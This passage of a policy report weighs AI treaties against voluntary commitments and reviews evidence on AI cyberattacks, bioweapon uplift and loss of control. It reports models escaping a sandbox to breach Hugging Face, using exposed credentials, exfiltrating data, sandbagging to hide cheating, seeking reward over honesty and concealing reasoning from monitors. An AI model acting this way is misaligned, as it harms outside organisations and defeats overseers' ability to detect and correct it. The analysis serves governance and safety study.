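Governments can also make agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards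 for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the minimum standards. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Still, appointing outside auditors at six companies by New Year would be much faster than negotiating any treaty, and later regulators could build on the auditors' experience.

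Trump had used a similar method in June, when he signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, as The Free Press noted in its introduction to *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026). Companies sometimes restrain themselves without being asked. To strengthen its safeguards, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continued, and the company alone will decide when the delay ends.

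Britain wants a political agreement among governments. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact has four aims:

- people oversee AI systems and stay in control of them;
- risks and incidents become known, through disclosure;
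- independent bodies check the systems;
- countries put AI to beneficial use.

The aims are close to those of the declaration by Finland and Norway, which Britain did not sign. The main difference is the forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. G20 declarations need consensus, however, so either country could weaken or block the text. A successful summit could do more than endorse principles, since a paragraph in a declaration was enough to found FATF. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, Britain could have neither international principles nor its own AI law.

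### How soft rules become law, or fail to

A government can drop any of these arrangements without breaking a treaty. American and Chinese leaders also agreed in 2023 to hold AI talks, but left their form and content unclear, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Military contacts between the two countries have long stopped and started, most recently with a suspension in August 2022, according to another Carnegie Endowment analysis (2023). A hotline that closed during a political crisis would be unavailable when it was most needed.

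Company promises are no more secure. The Biden administration collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and that October it issued an order requiring safety reporting. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office. Even Amodei, whose company has made many such promises, says only a law can ensure that most companies comply.

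Supporters of soft rules can reply that states also leave treaties, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. They also argue that soft rules can become binding, because officials get used to following them and negotiators can start from a text that has already had some use. MacCarthy and Schonander hope that technical talks between the two powers could lead to a wider international framework, though one without global regulation. Lee sees the hotline as a possible basis for international rules on emergency notification.

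Nuclear safety offers a close precedent for Lee's idea. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on how governments should report accidents that spread radiation across borders. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Negotiators then used the guidelines to draft the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It entered into force in October, and the Soviet Union joined before the end of the year.

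The guidelines made it possible to agree a treaty quickly, but they had already failed in the kind of accident they were written for. If AI follows the same course, today's vague language about a hotline could become a binding duty within months of a disaster, provided that the disaster is one people can recover from.

Voluntary rules have also become binding without a catastrophe, but more slowly. In 1989 two UN bodies began a voluntary system under which exporters were not to send certain dangerous chemicals to countries that had refused them. Governments made the system binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which took effect in 2004, fifteen years after the voluntary version began.

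Non-binding commitments on forests have never developed into a global treaty. Many rich countries wanted a forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, but developing countries, notably Malaysia and India, saw it as a threat to their control over their own resources. Governments settled for a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. After fifteen more years of talks in a series of UN forums, they adopted another non-binding text in 2007.

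UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI could also become a treaty. All 194 member states adopted it, including China, but the official who oversaw the drafting writes in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (Perfil, 2026) that they have carried it out unevenly, above all on transparency, accountability and the rule of law. Five years is too short to call it a failure, since the chemicals rules took nine years to become a treaty.

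The nuclear and forest cases differ in who would bear the burden. Every country near a reactor gains from early warning, and a country that reports an accident risks little except embarrassment. A forest treaty would have put most of the burden on the countries with the most forest. Incident reports on AI look more like the nuclear case, so the hotline has a fair chance of becoming a binding duty. A limit on training would fall mainly on the United States and China, so voluntary promises from their companies are much less likely to become binding.

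## How AI could be used to cause mass harm, and the evidence

Whether voluntary promises are enough depends on how much harm AI could do, and to whom. Weaponization is one of the two dangers behind the CIGI proposal's early safety protocol, and the argument for acting on it has four premises:

1. AI raises what attackers can do.
2. It widens the set of people who can do it.
3. Defences may not keep pace.
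4. The harm crosses borders, so no state can protect itself alone.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn of engineered pathogens that start a pandemic, cyberweapons that disrupt critical infrastructure around the world, and false information on a scale that provokes violence. They think terrorists, rogue states, organized criminals and careless individuals could gain these capabilities. They add that some defences, such as mass surveillance, could pose global risks of their own.

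The case for a treaty depends on all four premises. If AI helped only expert attackers, governments could concentrate on the few groups they already watch. If it helped defenders as much as attackers, faster security updates might do more good than a treaty. If the danger stayed within one country, national law could deal with it.

### Weaponization and military use

The CIGI proposal covers weaponization in its protocol on public safety (D) and the use of AI by armed forces in a separate one (G). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) also discusses military AI separately from the risks that civilian AI poses to peace. Armed forces may lawfully use many weapons in war, so governments mostly argue about how soldiers should use AI and how much human judgement they must keep, as in the talks on autonomous weapons. Starting a pandemic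 is always unlawful, so the issue there is who should have access to an AI system that could help someone do it.

A government's use of AI can fall under either protocol D or protocol G, because states, like other actors, can weaponize AI. A program that helps a gunner tell a tank from a tractor belongs under G. A model that helps a military laboratory design a pathogen belongs mainly under D, even if all the laboratory's staff are soldiers. Cyber attacks are harder to place, because an army's cyber unit and a criminal gang could use the same model against the same power grid.

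One workable reading is that D sets which systems may exist and who may have them, while G sets how armed forces may use the permitted ones. D's proposed duties fit this reading because they cover every system in a state's "sphere of effective control", including military systems. The major powers would probably ask for a military exception, which would leave some of the most capable attackers outside the rules.

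### Attacks on computer networks

To break into a computer system through its software, an attacker has to find a weakness and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked at these two abilities separately, using the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released this model only to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability.

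Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Some sceptics called the two models equal based on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy for both models that the scores could hardly differ.

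It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for searching for flaws, so organizations may have found more simply because they looked harder. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and the main gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. If so, part of the dangerous ability was already widely available when Anthropic restricted its model.

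Later models could attack a whole network without help. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a security company helped to build the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. It told each model to gain administrator control of the research systems, but gave it no login details or further guidance.

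| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve runs is a small sample, but twelve successes in twelve runs would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true success rate were below about 78%. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run cost about $50.

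Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows defence for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. But the models had no internet access or human help, and AISI regards the results as a minimum.

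An outside test of GPT-6 Astra was less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. AISI also called its network hardened, so the difference probably comes from the setup error, the missing defenders or a stricter definition of "hardened" at Irregular.

The low cost matters even if most real attacks would fail. At $168 per run, $100,000 would buy about 595 attempts. If one in a hundred worked, an attacker would achieve about six break-ins, though this leaves out the cost of getting a first foothold and getting around the safeguards. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security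 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably breach any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

Zero Energy does not measure the ability to cause mass harm. A thief who controls a company's research systems can ruin the company, but to endanger many lives an attacker would have to disable something like electricity or hospital care, in many places and for long enough that people could not cope. AISI's Cooling Tower test, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, is closer to that kind of harm. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model tested had failed.

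### Biological weapons

A pathogen could do far more harm than most cyber attacks because it spreads by itself. The evidence that AI would help someone make one is more mixed, and the results depend on whether researchers test people at a computer or in a laboratory.

Language models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also done four of the sets, and the novices with language models beat them on three.

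Anthropic found a similar effect in a small trial for the 2025 system card of its model Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored them. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who could also use the model without its safeguards averaged 63%, each with a margin of 13 points either way. The scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether the participants could carry them out.

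In the summer of 2025, a randomized laboratory trial of roughly the kind Righetti proposed assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The research organization Active Site reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Four of the novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those with only the internet. These numbers are far too small to detect a moderate benefit from AI.

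The results on single tasks suggest that AI gave a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the results, Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

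These studies support the main counterargument, that knowledge is only one of the barriers. Much laboratory skill comes from practice, and an attacker would also need equipment, materials and enough time to fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. But the trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and models from late 2026 are much more capable. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's ideas than a novice could.

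The companies' own ratings are precautionary. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI began to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, its label for models that could meaningfully help novices to create known threats, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. The CIGI proposal would have regulators take a similarly precautionary approach.

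Like chatbots, the specialized AI tools that scientists build for biology are a concern. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will protect less than its developers hope. Another AISI study tested removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The removal worked as a safeguard, but it may not stop someone who trains the model further.

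### How quickly dangerous abilities spread

Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in April 2026 that the most serious cyber attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that this was changing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The Zero Energy results support this indirectly, because if a model can carry out a whole attack, its user needs less skill. However, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

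The risk depends on how people can access a model as well as on how skilled it is. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor users, ban them and improve its safeguards. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses most of these options. Anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored.

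In mid-2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has started to widen.

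Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. A long AISI test cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can develop complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their comparison should be treated with some caution. AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open-weight models.

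A rule that binds only the leading developers would therefore delay attackers only briefly. A treaty might oblige those developers to keep every model with dangerous cyber skills behind strong safeguards, but if an outside developer published an equally capable open-weight model six or seven months later, attackers could use that one. Haigh expects open models with abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra to appear during 2027, before a treaty negotiated from scratch is likely to be in force.

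A limit on training has a related problem, because if the leaders stopped and their followers did not, the followers could catch up in about half a year at their recent pace. They might take longer if they depend on learning from the leaders' models, since a halt at the frontier would then slow them down too. Either way, a lasting rule would have to cover the followers and the release of model weights. The CIGI proposal suggests banning the release of dangerous open-weight models. The White House's voluntary reviews of powerful models do not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

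A ban on open-weight models would also have drawbacks. Organizations can run these models without sending data to the developer, and can adapt them to their own work. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Banning only the most dangerous open-weight models would preserve most of these benefits, but it would work only if testers could identify those models before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

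### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models, and have done so with some success. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Two British pilot schemes helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The security company Palo Alto Networks said AI models took less than three weeks to do a year's worth of its penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

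A security fix protects users only once they install it, and attackers can use it to develop exploits before then. A report from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders used to count on some delay between a fix and the first attack that exploited it. The NCSC now tells organizations to patch within hours, which many hospitals and small firms will find difficult.

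People who work with open models disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The Next Web quotes its head, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organizations, since a technology company with its own security engineers can use a new model within days. The growing danger is therefore mostly to organizations without such staff.

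Human defenders might also stop many of the attacks that succeed in simulations. Nobody was watching the network in Zero Energy during the 15 hours of a typical run, but a good security team might cut off the affected machines within the first few hours. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but hardly better at evading detection, where it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. A test with active defenders would show more about real risk than another successful attack on an unguarded network.

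Defence is slower in biology than in software. A software company can send an update to millions of computers in a day, but people have to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, and an infection can spread widely in the meantime.

### Whether a state can protect itself alone

A state can do a lot about cyber security by itself. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale and pace "once unimaginable", but has not created new kinds of attack. If old weaknesses are the main problem, a government can reduce the danger by getting its own organizations to fix them. The measures the NCSC recommended after the Zero Energy test, such as taking outdated systems offline, protecting administrator accounts and keeping tested backups, need no foreign cooperation.

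A state cannot control the models that attackers use on its own. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that other countries develop much of the technology Britain depends on. British law can require a British hospital to update its software, but it cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights, or a gang in a third country from running them. Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack recently took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, though an attack of that size is a national problem, far short of a global catastrophe.

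The case for joint action is stronger in biology, because a pandemic that starts in a country with poor laboratory security can spread to one with excellent security. National controls on dangerous materials also have gaps, since a buyer refused by suppliers in one country can try those in another. Biology is therefore the area that most needs a treaty, although the evidence that AI helps people cause harm is less certain there.

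## How people could lose control of AI systems, and the evidence

Weaponization needs somebody who wants to do harm. Loss of control does not, since it could start in a careful company that meant no harm to anyone. The argument that it could end in catastrophe, much as Cass-Beggs and colleagues make it, goes in five steps:

1. Developers are building AI agents that plan and act with less and less supervision.
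2. Training can give a system goals that differ from those its developers intended.
3. A system can reach many such goals more easily if nobody corrects it or switches it off, so it may deceive its operators, gather resources or evade shutdown.
4. No known method reliably prevents this.
5. A capable enough system could then do harm that people cannot reverse.

An AI system could avoid correction without being hostile to people. For example, a system that pursues only a high test score gets no score if someone switches it off halfway through the test. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that operators might be unable to switch off an agent that helped run financial markets, or one that could copy itself faster than they could shut down the copies.

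### Degrees of lost control

Most definitions of loss of control describe what the AI system does. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, for example, refers to systems that operate outside human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty system disrupted the food supply, people would have lost control of something they care about, whether or not the system had aims of its own.

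Chin and colleagues think control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals do not conflict. The list helps to locate a failure. If a company doesn't notice what its agents are doing, the failure is in sensing, and the company can perhaps still stop them once it finds out. But if it cannot reach the computers running copies of them, it lacks the means to intervene even after it notices.

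Control also depends on who is supposed to have it and over what. A developer can lose control of one agent while the country's power supply stays entirely in human hands. An earlier paper by Stix and colleagues (2025), which Chin and colleagues discuss, sorts losses of control by severity and persistence. The examples here are illustrations of that scheme:

| Example | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
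| A company misses an agent's unauthorized actions for a few days | Low to moderate | Ends when someone notices |
| Copies of an agent spread to outside computers, and nobody can find them all | High | Months or years |
| People cannot switch off the AI that runs a power grid without causing a blackout | High | Until they build a replacement |
| AI systems take over the institutions and weapons that people would need to resist them | Extreme | Permanent |

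Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already cause some loss of control, and that such losses have happened for a long time. A treaty that defined loss of control this broadly would cover many ordinary software failures. If it covered only permanent takeover, its duties would apply too late to help. The drafters would have to choose a level of severity in between, and probably attach different duties to different levels, such as reporting a brief lapse and halting an agent that is spreading.

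### How much agents can do alone

The best-known measure of autonomy comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

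According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 at the older rate (2^(12/7)) and about 10 at the newer one (2^(12/3.6)).

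Critics think these figures greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that an earlier version of the graph set a low bar by requiring success only half the time, and that its tasks covered only software development. METR's newer tasks include some that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

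Companies' internal figures also suggest shorter time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs the models.

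In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used a stricter standard of 80% success. He calculated that agents reach it on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times too high. If ability on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam found that it is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

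This is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon replace researchers, since an employer needs an agent to succeed nearly every time. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because an agent has to escape from a test environment only once. If each run had a 1% chance of an escape and the runs were independent, a company that did 300 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one escape.

### Whether training produces the intended goals

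AI companies train their strongest models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour doesn't reveal which it has learned.

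*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

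| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader, sometimes after noting the conflict in its written reasoning. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have done the opposite, breaking the promise more often when the leaders wanted the task finished.

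Two features of the design make the result more convincing. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model may recognise claims in a prompt as part of a test. They also always contrasted what the grader likes with what someone else likes, because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. To check the method, they deliberately trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

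The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, o3 followed the grader more as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities can give it an unintended goal, and that more training can strengthen that goal. They cover a narrow range of coding tasks, and a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another. They also do not show how the released o3 behaves, because OpenAI gave that model safety training.

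Reward-seeking does not amount to resisting correction, since a model that pursues a grader's approval may accept correction readily while the grader is watching. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite, describes a case closer to resistance. The model obtained a test's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A single episode can't show how common such concealment is, but a model that hides its misbehaviour is much harder to correct.

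### Why developers cannot simply train the problem away

Developers usually correct unwanted behavior by training the model on more situations in which that behavior lowers its score. This may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that predicts its grader well scores as highly as one that shares its developers' aims, which leaves training nothing to penalize. Tests have a similar weakness, since Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized a test of reward-seeking and gave the answer they expected the evaluators to want.

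Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity can pick up some of what the text leaves out. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's detectors found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account without mentioning one in its written reasoning.

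Such tools may be enough to manage today's models. According to Common Dreams, the Anthropic researcher Hubinger wrote that the field does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that developers can build powerful AI safely. Neither claim can be tested until much stronger models exist.

### The incidents at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026), the models went beyond their assigned task, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them complete the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing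 who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models, especially an unreleased research model, had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI had found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also covers unauthorized communication through a message board, which reappeared after a wipe.

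A wider review found more cases. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations that its models had misbehaved online during training or testing, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some models bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials. Others posted material on outside websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". Agents also sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

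Oversight worked better in another case, which involved the long-running OpenAI model that had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, OpenAI noticed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Oversight worked better mostly because staff were watching this model closely, an example of the sensing that Chin and colleagues describe.

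Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face attack meant. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, cautioned against saying that the AI had gone rogue, since people had chosen to relax the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation, and compared it to a student breaking into a teacher's house to steal the answers to a test. The two views are compatible, because OpenAI's staff made the attack possible but nobody told the models to carry it out. The attack is good evidence that an agent with an ordinary goal may take harmful steps to reach it, though the published accounts do not describe the models resisting when OpenAI moved to stop them.

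OpenAI then slowed its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a cyber risk threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the account.

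OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour should be short enough to interrupt an attack that lasts as long as those in AISI's Zero Energy test, if the detectors notice it. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models saves that computing power, which gives companies a reason to want a common rule.

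A research model gained limited internet access despite the stronger controls, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October.

### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to a global disaster, and the step from a break-in to permanent harm is the weakest part of the argument. The models at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. To disempower humanity, a system would have to gain far more resources, keep them while people and other AI systems fought back, and plan well over a long period in situations it had not been trained for. METR's results on judgement suggest that current models are poor at such planning. OpenAI could also still pause its models.

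Amodei replies that the agents' limited abilities constrained the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. The internet takeover he fears might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The world could recover from a disaster of that size, which would be comparable to a major war or earthquake. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards, but that is a forecast about future systems.

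People who expect worse mostly argue that AI will speed up its own development. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects systems produced by AI-accelerated development to be able to develop new weapons quickly and overpower human civilization. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or the government could be overthrown. Mother Jones describes such short timelines as outliers. Even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

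The main new evidence for a speed-up is a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic removed the most important data, which it considered commercially sensitive. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. A doubling would also fall far short of an explosion, since it would bring two years of progress in one. Whether the pace kept rising would depend on whether AI could take over the parts of research that need judgement.

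The incidents are therefore strong evidence that people can briefly lose control of AI systems, but only weak evidence that they could lose it permanently. Nobody has seen an AI system seize and hold power, as sceptics can fairly say. But if the harm would be irreversible, direct proof would come too late to rely on. Better signs to watch for would be agents that resist shutdown outside a test, copies of AI systems that their operators cannot find, and a sharp rise in agents' success on long tasks in real research.

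### Why the risk crosses borders

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so one country's police and courts could deal with the July attack. An agent on the internet could just as easily have broken into a company in Brazil or Japan, whose government has no authority over OpenAI's research clusters. If copies of an agent reached computers in twenty countries, shutting them all down would require action in all twenty.

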